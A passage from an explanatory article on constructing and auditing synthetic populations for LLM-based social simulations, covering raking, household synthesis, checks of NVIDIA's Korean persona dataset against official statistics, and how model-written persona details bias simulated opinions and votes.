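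Totals alone can't reveal this error. The best protection is a tract table that crosses the two attributes. For example, the American Community Survey publishes household income by the race of the householder, and a program can use that table as a target instead of the two separate totals. The microdata are then needed only for the links that no tract table covers.

Researchers often combine raking with copying. *A national synthetic populations dataset for the United States* (2025) starts from survey tables for 2015–2019. Its program rakes these tables to estimate how many households of each kind an area has, then draws matching households and people from the microdata.

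### Empty cells and fractions of people

Raking only multiplies cell values, so a cell that starts at zero stays at zero. Sometimes zero is correct because the combination doesn't occur, such as six-year-olds who own cars. More often, people with that combination exist but the sample missed them. If 50 people in an area of 100,000 share some combination of attributes, a 1% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A five-year file, which covers about 5% of the population, still has about an 8% chance of missing them all.

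These gaps become more common as the modeller adds attributes. Eight age bands, two sexes, five race groups, ten income bands and five levels of education make 4,000 cells. A 1% sample of 100,000 people has about 1,000 records, so at least 3,000 cells must be empty. If every cell for a category is empty, as when a race group has 12 residents in the tract but none in the microdata, the program has no records to scale up and can't match the census total for that category.

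The usual repairs are to merge categories, borrow records from neighbouring areas or put a very small number in the empty cells. For the last of these, the modeller has to decide which cells should stay at zero, because filling all of them would bring impossible combinations, such as six-year-old car owners, back into the population.

Raking also produces fractional counts. If 1,000 adults are spread over 4,000 cells, the average cell holds a quarter of a person, and ordinary rounding would remove most of the population. A program can instead draw 1,000 whole agents at random, choosing each cell with probability proportional to its value. This keeps the population the right size but adds some random error, which affects small groups most.

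### Keeping households together

Many simulations need households as well as individuals. A program that draws people one at a time can't ensure that a child has a parent. Copying whole households from the microdata solves this, but each household adds several people at once, which makes it harder to match the household count and the population count at the same time.

Suppose a tract has 100 households and 80 children, and the microdata contain only people living alone and couples with two children. If the program starts with 50 households of each type, it has 100 children. A variant of raking called iterative proportional updating multiplies the number of families by 0.8, which gives 80 children but only 90 households. It then scales both household types up by 100/90, which restores the 100 households but gives about 89 children. Repeating these two steps converges to 60 people living alone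 and 40 families.

The University of Pittsburgh's *Precision Synthetic Populations* applies this method to US census data. It matches household income and size together with the age, race and sex of household members, converts the fractional weights into whole households, and places each household using a map of where people are at night.

Matching the number and sizes of households doesn't guarantee realistic families. A modeller who simulates care for elderly relatives needs grandparents in the right homes, and can check this only by comparing the generated population with a table of household types.

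### When the totals are uncertain

All of these methods treat the official totals as exact, although many totals for small areas are estimates. The American Community Survey reaches only some of a tract's residents, and the Census Bureau publishes a margin of error with each figure. Suppose the invented tract's count of 500 low-income adults had a margin of error of 100. Raking to 400 gives about 328 low-income Black adults and raking to 600 gives about 454, so the 395 in the worked example is only a rough estimate.

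Privacy protection adds a different kind of error. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau added random noise to most of its published counts to prevent anyone from reconstructing an individual's answers. The noise has little effect on counts for a whole city, but it can be large relative to the count for a small group in a small area.

Noise and sampling error can also make tables contradict one another. If the age table adds up to 1,012 adults and the income table to 988, raking will alternate between the two totals and never converge. The modeller can prevent this by choosing one total and rescaling the other tables to match it. The modeller can then check whether the remaining uncertainty matters by building several populations, with totals drawn from within the margins of error, and running the simulation on each. If a result appears in only some of these populations, it depends on the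 noise in the tables.

### Selecting from a pool of real users

Social media accounts contain the opinions, hobbies and habits of speech that census records lack. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used them to build the agents in *SocioVerse*, the forerunner of SocioVerse2. They collected posts from about 1 million users of X and 9.2 million users of Rednote, a Chinese platform, after filtering out advertisers and bots.

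To match such a pool to a census, the researchers needed the users' demographic attributes, but accounts seldom state an age or an income. The researchers used several LLMs to guess the attributes of some users, and people checked and corrected the guesses. The researchers then trained classifiers on the corrected labels and used these classifiers to label every user in the pool with 15 attributes, including race, income, religion and political party.

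One simulation of a US presidential election took target shares for 12 attributes from the Census Bureau and the American National Election Studies, combined them by raking, and drew 331,836 agents from the users of X. That is about one agent for every thousand Americans, but it is also a third of the available pool, so the simulation may have run short of people who rarely post, such as elderly rural people. If so, it had to reuse some accounts or accept a mismatch with the target shares.

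Wrong labels are harder to notice than missing people. Suppose 5% of users are over 65, and a classifier recognises 80% of them but also mislabels 5% of everyone else as over 65. Out of 1,000 users, it will label 40 correctly as over 65 and about 48 wrongly. The simulated population could match the census share of over-65s exactly, even though most of the agents in that group were based on younger users.

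With Qwen2.5-72B, one of the LLMs tested, the simulation picked the right winner in 92% of states. Most states are safe for one party, so the 80% it achieved in battleground states is more informative. Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each had contributed:

| Battleground states | Correct winners | Typical error in vote share |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5-72B* | | |
| Full method | 80% | 3.1 points |
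| Without users' past posts | 80% | 3.3 points |
| Without posts, and with random demographics | 60% | 37.0 points |
| *Llama 3 70B* | | |
| Full method | 73% | 4.5 points |
| Without users' past posts | 53% | 5.1 points |
| Without posts, and with random demographics | 60% | 38.6 points |

The mix of people clearly mattered much more than their posts for getting vote shares right. But the random mix also scrambled party and ideology, which nearly determine how a person votes, so the test can't show how much a researcher would gain by matching on census attributes alone.

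Importance sampling is an alternative to raking for selecting people from a pool. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, an LLM writes descriptions of people from their long-term social media data, a filter removes low-quality descriptions, and importance sampling brings the set closer to the real population. It does this by giving more weight to people from under-represented groups. If over-65s are 20% of adults but 4% of the pool, each of them gets five times the weight they would otherwise have. The method can't help a group with nobody in the pool, and if a group has only three members, those three will be selected repeatedly.

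### Asking a language model to build the households

Many countries publish no usable microdata. In *A large language model framework for sample-free population synthesis*, Jones, Dawson and Mills (2026) gave an LLM only census totals and had it supply the missing relationships between attributes from what it had learned in training.

The program sends the LLM a prompt with instructions, the permitted values, the target percentages and the percentages in the population built so far. The LLM replies with one or more households, listing each member's age, gender and relationship to the head. The program checks the format and a few rules, for example that parents are older than their children and that no child lives alone. It adds valid households to the population and returns invalid ones with an error message. Then it recalculates the percentages and asks the LLM for more households.

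The running percentages are essential because an LLM apparently can't match a target such as 14% without being given the current figure. In an early trial, the researchers gave the LLM the targets but not the current state of the population, and the results fitted poorly.

To measure accuracy, Jones and colleagues used the standardised root mean square error,

SRMSE = √(n Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²),

where n is the number of categories, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the real and synthetic shares of category i. Zero is a perfect match, and dividing the result by n gives the typical error in a category's share. They used GPT-4o to build 500 households for each of 109 countries. The median error was 0.003 for gender, 0.026 for household size, 0.062 for household type and 0.128 for age. With nine age bands, that last figure means a typical error of about 1.4 percentage points per band.

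The worst results were for Qatar, the Maldives and Jordan. Qatar and the Maldives have many more men than women because of migrant labour, and Jordan hosts many refugees. Unusual tracts have the same problem when their populations are built from the wider area's microdata. Here the populations come from an LLM, which defaults to the demographics of a typical country.

A larger test in Newcastle upon Tyne, with 97,238 people in 42,500 households, gives a better idea of whether the LLM gets combinations of attributes right. The test compared the synthetic population with census tables that cross two or more attributes and were not in the prompt. R², where 1 is a perfect fit, ranged from 0.573 to 0.994. The fit was best for tables such as household size by gender, which are easy to match because roughly half the people in most kinds of household are women. Tables that involved age and household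 type were harder to match.

Some details of family life were wrong. In real Newcastle couples, the man is typically about a year older, but in the synthetic couples the gap clustered at two years in either direction, and couples of the same age were missing. The LLM also produced too many couples and too few households of unrelated adults, a serious fault in a university city. In Dar es Salaam, households of nine or more made up 0.05% of the population instead of 3.6%, so an epidemic model built on this population would leave out nearly all the homes where infection could reach the most people at once.

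Jones and colleagues also compared their method with iterative proportional updating in one Newcastle neighbourhood of 883 households, building 20 populations with each:

| | LLM | Iterative proportional updating |
|---|---|---|
| Error for age | 0.013 | 0.058 |
| Error for gender | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Error for household size | 0.064 | 0.074 |
| Error for household type | 0.206 | 0.081 |
| Time per population | 15 minutes | under 1.5 seconds |
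| Cost per population | £1.91 | negligible |

The LLM did better on three of the four measures, but its average error was higher because its error on household type was so large. All four measures concern totals, which raking can usually fit well, so the comparison doesn't show which method reproduces combinations of characteristics more accurately. There is little reason to pay for the LLM where good microdata exist.

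Asking for ten households at a time cut the cost by 70% and improved the overall fit. The wording of the instructions was a bigger problem. When the researchers tried 15 versions with GPT-4o, eight failed to produce a valid population, mostly because the replies were badly formatted. Grok-3 succeeded with all 15. GPT-4o is now an old model, and even at the time some slower reasoning models matched the totals much more closely. Formatting failures and errors in the totals may therefore be mostly solved, but a newer model would still have to guess the combinations.

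None of these populations included race or income. If an LLM added those attributes to an American population from separate totals for race and income, its own assumptions would determine how often Black residents are poor, and any stereotype in those assumptions would be built into the population before the simulation began.

It is safer to use the LLM to generate input data for the older methods. Jones and colleagues suggest treating LLM-generated households as substitute microdata and reweighting them to official totals. Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), feeding LLM-generated answers to a health survey into a conventional synthesis program. They found the generated data promising as a supplement to real surveys, but not yet good enough to replace them. Reweighting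 can correct the totals in such data, but the odds ratios will still come from the LLM.

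## Checking the population against official statistics

A researcher can compare a finished population with official tables before prompting a model, regardless of how the population was built. This check matters most for ready-made populations, because their users did not choose the source tables, the date of those tables or the links between attributes.

### Measuring the gap between two tables

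The usual measure is the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |q_c − p_c|,

where p_c is the official share of people in cell c and q_c is the synthetic share. In the invented tract of 1,000 adults, the raked table and the separate draws differed by 9.5 points in each of the four cells. The differences add up to 38 points, and half of that gives 0.19, the share of people in the wrong cell. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced person is missing from one cell and surplus in another.

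The distance is the largest difference between the two tables in the share of people belonging to any group formed from these cells. Black adults are 60% of both populations, so the difference for that group is zero. The difference is largest for low-income Black and high-income White adults combined, who are 69% of people in one table and 50% in the other.

The same distance can limit the error in a simulated average, but only if the agents in each cell behave, on average, like the real people in that cell. The share of agents who answer yes to a question then can't be wrong by more than 19 points. It would be that wrong only if everyone in the two undersized cells said yes and everyone else said no. If the true rates across cells ranged only from 30% to 50%, the error would be at most a fifth of 19 points, or 3.8 points.

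Distances from different tables are hard to compare. Merging cells can only lower the distance, so a population can look more accurate when it is checked against a coarser table. *A Generative Framework for the Creation of Multi-Attribute Geographically-Explicit Synthetic Population* (2026) reports an average distance of 0.116 over 3,000 cells, which could be a better result than a smaller distance over 20 cells.

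### A million ready-made Koreans

In April 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a free file of one million invented adults aged 19 to 99. Each record has demographic fields, such as age, province and occupation, and seven short written descriptions. A probabilistic graphical model (a network of linked probability tables) generates the demographic fields, and an LLM then writes the descriptions. The file belongs to a collection of ten regional datasets that researchers already use as a source of agents. For example, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses the Korean and US files for its simulated citizens.

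NVIDIA staff describe the quality of the data differently. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, call the correlations between attributes "statistically faithful". Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, are more cautious. They write that the US version encodes "selected joint distributions" from census tables, and warn that sampling from chosen distributions doesn't guarantee a match with a real population.

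### Sex, age and province

*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared the Korean file with official counts across 204 cells (two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces). Its main reference was the resident register for April 2026, which Korean pollsters use to weight their surveys.

| Population compared with the April 2026 register | Distance |
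|---|---|
| Correct totals, but no links between sex, age and province | 0.0520 |
| The dataset as released | 0.0181 |
| The dataset after raking | 0.0073 |
| One million people drawn at random from the register's own distribution | 0.0051 |

A distance of 0.0181 means the share of any group defined by these attributes is off by at most 1.81 percentage points, which is the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people. The largest error in any one cell is 0.15 points, for women aged 70 and over in Seoul.

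Sex, age and province are only weakly related in Korea, so a program that ignored every link between them would still have a distance of 0.0520 (top row of the table), which might look like a good result. The raked dataset is the fair one to compare with this baseline because both have the right totals. Its distance is a seventh as large, so the dataset preserves most of the pattern linking the three variables.

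### The date, and who counts as a resident

Song and Hong repeated the comparison with 19 monthly editions of the register, from April 2023 to April 2026. The dataset stayed the same, but its distance from the register ranged from 0.0075, for January 2025, to 0.0222. The register changed by 0.0160 between January 2025 and April 2026, more than twice the dataset's distance from the January 2025 edition.

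Korea's rapid ageing explains much of this. Lee (2026), in *Foreign population tops 4% as Korea grapples with aging workforce*, reported that older people passed 20% of the population in 2025. People aged 70 and over are 15.2% of adults in the dataset, the same share as on the register in January 2025, but their share on the register had risen to 16.3% by April 2026. A researcher who compared the dataset only with the April register might conclude that NVIDIA's method generates too few older people, when the dataset is just out of date.

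The answer also depends on whom the official count includes:

| Official count | Whom it includes | Distance, late 2024 | Distance, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident register | Korean nationals, including those living abroad | 0.0083 | 0.0125 |
| Census, nationals | Korean nationals living in Korea | 0.0056 | 0.0139 |
| Census, everyone | Nationals and foreigners who have lived in Korea for at least three months | 0.0142 | 0.0149 |

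Including foreigners changes the age structure because migrants tend to be young. Jun (2026) reported in *1 in 10 residents of Korea in their 20s, 30s* that people with migrant backgrounds, a broader group than foreigners, made up 5.4% of all residents of Korea but 10% of those in their twenties.

The best score, 0.0056 against the 2024 census of nationals, is within the range that Song and Hong would expect by chance in a sample of a million records from that census. This doesn't prove that NVIDIA used that census, and the dataset's documentation doesn't identify the tables or their dates. The right reference depends on the simulation and may not be the closest match. An election simulation needs the people who can vote, while an epidemic simulation needs everyone physically present, including foreign workers. The dataset's worst score is therefore the relevant one for an epidemic simulation.

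Synthetic populations go out of date elsewhere too. Darsel, Côme and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time*, built populations of the Paris region from 2013 census data and compared them with each year's census up to 2021. For a plain 1% sample of the 2013 records, the average error in the totals grew about tenfold over those eight years, and the average error across combinations of three attributes tripled. For populations from a generative model, error grew by a much smaller factor, mainly because it was higher to begin with.

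### Reweighting a finished dataset

A user can correct an outdated file without rebuilding it. Where the official table covers every combination, each record gets the weight

w = official share of its cell / dataset's share of its cell.

Importance sampling uses the same ratio and reduces the distance to zero when a full table is available. When only totals are available, raking produces the weights and leaves a small distance, such as the 0.0073 above.

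Song and Hong's weights were all close to 1, ranging from 0.913 to 1.093 with raking and from 0.874 to 1.235 with the full table, so no small set of records has to represent a large missing group. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², but here it is still about 998,000 out of a million, so the correction loses almost no precision.

Finer categories are harder to correct because reweighting can't fill empty cells. Using single years of age gives 2,754 cells, and the 25 that are empty in the dataset stay empty. Reweighting also updates only the attributes used to compute the weights. In Darsel and colleagues' tests, raking to current totals for all eight attributes worked best. Raking to only sex, age and area, for which France publishes projections, gave limited improvement.

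As with a raked table, the program draws whole agents at random in proportion to the weights. Chance then becomes the larger source of error. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so if a million records give a distance of 0.0051 by chance alone, 1,000 agents will give roughly 0.16. That distance is the error for the worst group anyone could pick after seeing the draw, but the share of a group chosen in advance will usually be off by no more than about three percentage points. Fixing the number of agents per cell beforehand removes much of this error.

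### Where the same dataset fails

In *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, Bae (2026) tested other combinations in the same file. The totals for age, sex and province again closely matched official figures, though the share of people with bachelor's degrees was 7.1 percentage points too high. Three joint distributions did not match the official figures.

Bae compared the dataset with official statistics using Cramér's V, which measures how strongly attributes are associated, from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). A combination of attributes failed if its V in the dataset was less than 0.7 times the official value.

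| Combination | V in dataset | Official V | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | Women are 29% of plant and machine operators, instead of 10% |
| Degree subject and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 40% of education graduates work in professional jobs, instead of 83% |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 1.1% of men aged 19–25 are on active duty, but the real figure for ages 19–22 is about 26–29% |

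For sex and occupation, Bae used official employment figures for late 2025. The dataset gives occupations as free text, so a program sorted 2,120 job titles into nine official classes. After Bae reviewed 757 of the titles by hand, the ratio of the two V values rose from 0.58 to between 0.71 and 0.73, just enough to pass. Whether the dataset passes therefore depends on the sorting and on a somewhat arbitrary threshold, but the underlying gap appears in both versions, with women making up 29% of machine operators in each. The dataset also has too few women in clerical jobs (41% instead of 53%), so its occupations are less divided by sex than Korea's are.

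The test of degree subjects compared the dataset with a survey of recent university graduates. Engineering graduates are 15 percentage points more likely than arts graduates to be plant or machine operators in the survey, but only one point more likely in the dataset. Recent graduates are an imperfect comparison for adults of all ages, but the mismatch was just as large when Bae kept only graduates aged 23 to 26. The survey dates from 2018, which could explain some of the smaller gaps but is very unlikely to explain a gap of 43 points.

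There was no direct table for military service, so Bae estimated the expected share from conscription figures and the number of young men. The age bands don't quite match, but even if no one aged 23 to 25 were serving, about 15% of men aged 19 to 25 would be on active duty. In the dataset, active service is most common at ages 31 to 35, long after most Korean men have finished it.

A combination of variables can also pass this test and still be wrong. The link between sex, age and being in the labour force was about as strong as it should be (Cramér's V of 0.420 against 0.386), but 61% of men in their twenties were in the labour force instead of 45%, and 28% of women over 60 instead of 41%. Cramér's V measures the strength of a link, not its direction, so researchers also need to compare the individual cells.

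To see how these errors affect predictions, Bae also trained a simple model on the dataset to predict a person's occupation from sex, age and education. The predicted mix of occupations almost exactly matched the actual mix in records held back from the same dataset, with a distance of 0.001 between them, but the distance rose to 0.159 for 816 employed people from a real Korean survey.

### The same test in other countries

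Bae then checked six more of NVIDIA's national datasets, counting the occupational groups in which women's share was less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times the official share. Korea had four such groups out of nine, the United States five out of ten, India four out of eight, Singapore four out of seven, Brazil one out of six and France none out of six. Japan, where the comparison used industries instead of occupations, had two out of seven. In the US dataset, about half of construction labourers are women, compared with about 4% in reality.

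These failure counts can't be used to rank the countries, because they depend on how broad the categories are and which reference statistics are used. Broad categories hide errors, and the French file has only eight occupation labels. Merging the Korean occupations into six groups cut the number of failures from four to two. Using India's 2011 census as the reference instead of its recent labour survey raised the number from four to seven.

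### How the two audits fit together

Song and Hong's good result is compatible with Bae's bad ones because they concern different combinations of attributes. A population can match official statistics on sex, age and province even if its jobs are assigned to the wrong kinds of people.

The documentation gives some warning of this. According to the passage Bae quotes, sex, income, education and degree subject "influence occupation assignment independently and interaction effects are not modelled", so being a woman changes the chance of a given job in the same way whatever the person studied. NVIDIA states no such assumption for sex, age and province, where the match is good. But the passage doesn't mention military service, and a lack of interactions wouldn't by itself weaken the direct link between sex and occupation. Documentation therefore helps in deciding what to test first, but it won't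 list every fault.

The assumptions also differ between countries. In the US dataset, NVIDIA (2025) treats occupation as independent of zip code once education, age and sex are known. A 45-year-old man in Manhattan is therefore as likely to be a farmer as a 45-year-old man in rural Kansas with the same education. That may be harmless in a national opinion survey, but not in a simulation of neighbourhoods. For Japan, NVIDIA treats occupation as independent of education once prefecture and sex are known. A surgeon in that dataset is therefore as likely to have left school at 15 as anyone else of the same sex in the same prefecture.

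### Impossible people

Some errors involve too few people to affect the distance much. Darsel and colleagues flag a record if any two of its values never occur together in the real data. In the Korean file, Bae found too many 99-year-old men in every province and empty cells for some ages between 90 and 97. A rule against impossible combinations would miss the excess because men of 99 exist, but a plot of the population by single year of age would show it at once.

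The opposite mistake is to delete people who are rare but possible. *Animarium* (2026), a report on synthetic populations for Italian municipalities, distinguishes impossible combinations from rare ones by checking whether they are missing everywhere. Eight pairings of age and education were impossible in every municipality. Young widowed people were missing from most municipalities but present in Bologna, so a program should treat their absence from a small town as a gap in the data, not as proof that they can't exist there.

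### A checklist

1. Write down the official table, its date and whom it counts. Choose the one that describes the people in the simulation, even if another gives a better score.
2. List the combinations that the simulation depends on, and begin with any that the documentation treats as independent. A simulation of infection at work needs occupation by age and area, for instance, and a good score on sex by province won't help it.
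3. Calculate the distance for each combination, along with the distance for a population that has the right totals but no links, and the distance expected from chance. Then look at the largest errors in individual cells.
4. Search for impossible pairs of values, and plot ages one year at a time.
5. Reweight whole records and report the range of the weights. Changing a single field instead, such as turning a nurse into a welder, leaves a written description that contradicts it. If some weights are very large, a few records are standing in for many people, and a different source may be better.
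6. Check again after drawing the agents, and whenever new official figures come out.

### What a perfect score would leave untested

Weighting Nemotron-Personas-Korea by the full table makes it match the official statistics exactly on sex, age and province, but Bae's findings would barely change. Because every weight lies between 0.874 and 1.235, reweighting could lower women's share of machine operators from 29% to no less than 23%, which is still more than twice the real figure.

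A simulated population could match the census on every attribute and still behave unrealistically. Song and Hong cite a simulation study of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error, because the people who answered differed from others in the same demographic group. LLM agents may also differ from real people with the same demographics, and comparing demographic tables cannot detect this.

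The limit on the error also applies only to averages of separate answers. On the street where households leave once enough others have gone, the number of departures needed to make a household leave ranged from 1 to 100, and everybody left. If one household needed 2 departures instead of 1, the distance between the original street and the changed one would be only 0.01, but nobody else would move after the first departure.

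## Turning a census record into a profile the model can act on

A population that passes these checks is still a table of codes, with rows such as "58, male, White, Ohio". A researcher can give an LLM the row as it stands, or first have a model expand it into a description of a person. The description reads much more like a real person, but the model often makes up the extra facts.

### One record written four ways

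*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of profile that differ in how much of the text a model writes. The table shows what each might look like for one hypothetical man. Words in bold do not come from his record.

| Kind of profile | Text given to the model |
|---|---|
| Bare fields | Age 58. Male. White. Lives in Ohio. |
| Fields plus model-filled facts | Age 58. Male. White. Lives in Ohio. **Married. High-school diploma. Machinist. Household income $64,000.** |
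| Fields plus model-filled opinions and tastes | All of the above, and: **Methodist. Political moderate. Conscientious and friendly. Enjoys fishing and restoring old cars.** |
| Free biography | **Tom** is a 58-year-old white man from Ohio **who takes pride in teaching his trade to younger machinists. He loves his family, volunteers at the food bank and worries about pollution in Lake Erie.** |

Census microdata include marital status, education, occupation and income, so a researcher who copied whole records would already have them. If a model fills them in instead, its assumptions about, say, 58-year-old white men in Ohio replace the real joint distribution. No US census records a person's religion or politics, so the model must infer those from only a few facts.

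The biography mixes sourced and invented details in the same sentence, and nothing marks the worry about Lake Erie as a guess. When the agent later votes on a water tax, the model will treat that worry as a fact about Tom.

Some prompts ask the model to invent details that census data could supply. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one type of profile starts from sex, age, education and income. A model playing a "creative writer" expands these into a 120–150 word description, adding a name, race, occupation, family situation and most memorable experience. In a city simulation, a prompt like this would undo much of the work of building the population, because a tract that is 60% Black in the population file could have a quite different racial make-up once the model had assigned everyone a race.

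### A million profiles, three elections and 500 questions

Li and colleagues generated about one million profiles with six open models, using 1,000 profiles per state. The simulated people voted in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and answered 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. The richer profiles build on the same kind of demographic record as the bare ones, so a difference in the results suggests that the added text caused it.

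The more of the profile a model had written, the further the results moved from reality. In the simulated elections they moved towards the Democrats, until every state voted Democratic in one condition.

For opinions, researchers who use OpinionQA usually compare real and simulated answers with an alignment score. For a question with N ordered options, it is

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1),

averaged over all the questions. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of real people choose the four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the agents' shares are 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%. W is then 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. If every agent chose the second option, the score would still be 0.73. A score that looks respectable can therefore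 hide a population with no disagreement in it, and a fall of a few hundredths can matter.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the wording of the profiles. The profiles became more positive and subjective as the model wrote more of the text. The biographies were full of words about affection, pride and community, and rarely mentioned hardship. LLMs likely associate people described this way with liberal opinions, which would explain the votes, but word counts can't prove this.

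*Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Dodds and Danforth) compared model-generated social personas with real people in Bangladesh and also found more positive sentiment in the generated ones (5.99 against 5.60).

One of the six models, Yi-34B, did not follow the general trend, so letting a model write does not always cause the drift. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. Some of the opinion questions had no real answers to compare with, so a shift between kinds of profile on those questions shows that the added text changed the answers, but not which answers were closer to the truth.

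### Whether the pattern holds with newer models

Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, reused some of these profiles with a newer model. They asked GPT-4.1 how each person would vote in 2024, using 1,000 bare profiles and 1,000 with model-filled facts for each of nine states. With the bare profiles, it predicted the correct winner in every state except Nevada. With the model-filled facts, it was right in five states, and the predicted Democratic share was higher in all nine than with the bare profiles.

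Agents with bare profiles picked the right winner in eight states, but they did so by exaggerating how reliably each state votes for one party, which works only when the state is safe. In California, 98.2% of these agents voted for Harris and none for Trump, while the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%.

GPT-4.1 cast the votes using profiles whose extra facts had been chosen from lists of options by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. The experiment shows that a newer model reading those facts still drifts in the same direction, but not whether a newer model would have invented better ones. Li and Yao also left the profiles with invented opinions out of the election test. They used them in simulated conversations, where the characters rarely showed any emotion except optimism, and introverts talked like extroverts.

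The same study has evidence that more detail can help if it is real. For each of 100 respondents to a Pew survey, Li and Yao gave GPT-4.1 the person's answers on 33 mostly factual items and had it predict that person's views on four health questions. They then added 30 of the person's answers about health habits and beliefs.

| Question | Share of the survey giving the commoner answer | Accuracy with 33 facts | Accuracy with 30 more real answers |
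|---|---|---|---|
| Do the benefits of childhood vaccines outweigh the risks? | 90% | 89% | 94% |
| Do the benefits of COVID-19 vaccines outweigh the risks? | 68% | 82% | 88% |
| Should schools require vaccination? | 70% | 75% | 81% |
| Are modern medical treatments worth their cost? | 51% | 59% | 75% |

On childhood vaccines, a program that always gave the more common answer would have done about as well as GPT-4.1 did with the facts alone. The real gain is on the last question, where opinion is evenly split. Unsurprisingly, people's other views on medicine help predict their answer to it, but a modeller with only census data doesn't have those views to add.

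Other work suggests that length and irrelevant details cause problems no matter who writes the text. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, added attributes to profiles one at a time and measured the distance between the profiles in the model's internal representation. In one model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.38 for profiles with only age and gender to less than 6 for the most detailed ones. Adding facts that should have distinguished people made their representations more similar.

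The researchers also tested predictions of consumer behaviour, which distances inside a model don't directly measure. Predictions from profiles with only age and gender were right 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% for ones written by experts. The expert-written profiles did no better than the model-written ones, so details invented by the model can't be the whole problem. However, both kinds described a brand's ideal customer, so neither added any facts about the person whose behaviour was being predicted.

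Fröhling and colleagues review earlier experiments that also support short profiles. In one, irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour reduced accuracy on tasks with a correct answer by up to 30 percentage points. In another, a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as a combination of demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. They also cite a 2026 study in which longer lists of attributes made the answers more realistic, so short profiles are not always better.

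The pattern in Li and colleagues' results has therefore held up in the one direct repeat, but only for facts invented by an old model. More broadly, the newer work suggests that detail helps when it is true of the person and relevant to the decision.

### The case for inventing detail anyway

Census fields omit the beliefs, habits and personal history that often best predict a decision. In one study that Fröhling and colleagues cite, agreement between people with the same basic demographics clustered around 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

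Two agents with the same bare profile in the same situation get the same prompt. Random sampling may still make their replies differ, but it can't make one agent consistently more cautious than the other from day to day.

*Agentic Society* (Bai, Sun and Yin, 2024) made an early proposal to take a "skeleton" of demographic facts from census data and have an LLM add the "texture" of a life. It compares LLMs to image generators, which are good at drawing realistic fur but may give an animal the wrong shape unless they start from an outline. Like the LLM-built households of Jones and colleagues, this approach relies on what a model has learned about how attributes go together, but it extends the idea to tastes and habits.

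Bai and colleagues deserve credit for testing whether their generated profiles resemble a real population. They took about 60 basic profiles from a widely used file of US census records, which they acknowledged was outdated, and used the Chinese model GLM-4 to write the biographies.

One record describes a divorced white woman of 39 with a doctorate, who works 40 hours a week for a state government and earns over $50,000. GLM-4 expanded it more than once. In one version she dresses with sophistication and others seek her advice. In another she has a close circle of friends, does yoga, goes to gallery openings and campaigns on social issues. These expansions add variety that identical census fields can't provide. But in each version she is successful, admired and made stronger by her divorce, and in none is she lonely, bored or in debt.

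GLM-4 also misinterpreted parts of the record when writing the biographies. The file codes education as a number, and the highest, 16, means a doctorate. GLM-4 turned this into "16 years of education", which is about what an American needs for a bachelor's degree. The entry "Not-in-family" means that she doesn't live with relatives, but GLM-4 inferred from it that she values her independence.

Bai and colleagues then gave the characters a standard 120-question personality test. Average agreeableness was between about 90 and 94 in every age group, and average neuroticism between 6 and 19. Both averages are close to 50 in the British and German comparison surveys. The scales may not be equivalent, so the exact gaps mean little, but the characters clearly skew towards admirable personalities. GLM-4's stated reasons show how the text it invented shaped its later answers. For one character, it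 rated "Dislike myself" as very inaccurate because of the positive self-image implied by the background it had written.

In the last step, GLM-4 used the test scores to write a fuller profile. It described the divorced state employee as having "an unwavering spirit", although her census record contained no information about her mood. The researchers concluded that GLM-4 showed only weak signs of matching a real population, and attributed this to its training to be well behaved.

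*Anamnesis* (2026) describes a platform that works in the opposite order, generating a life story first and labeling its demographics afterward. Base models, which have not been trained to be polite assistants, answer open-ended interview questions as an unspecified person, producing a story of several paragraphs. A model then answers multiple-choice questions about the character's demographics, and the platform selects stories whose labels match the target population. Base models may write fewer flattering biographies, but the demographic labels are also guesses, so the method is closer to selecting users from a social media pool than to starting from a census record.

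Long stories can also be less varied than they look. *Synonymix* (2026) used an open model from OpenAI to generate life stories, which had different facts but very similar structure and style. Several characters' stories mentioned a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor. Asking the model for less probable stories didn't get rid of the stock details.

A simulation needs agents that act differently from one another. The agents in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* had the written descriptions from NVIDIA's files, yet two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real people. Detail written by a model doesn't reliably restore the variety that demographic fields alone lack. Better-sourced alternatives include traits drawn from published studies, interviews with real people, and profiles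 selected to match personality data.

### Wording that carries assumptions

Even a profile with no invented facts has to be put into words, and the words can add information of their own.

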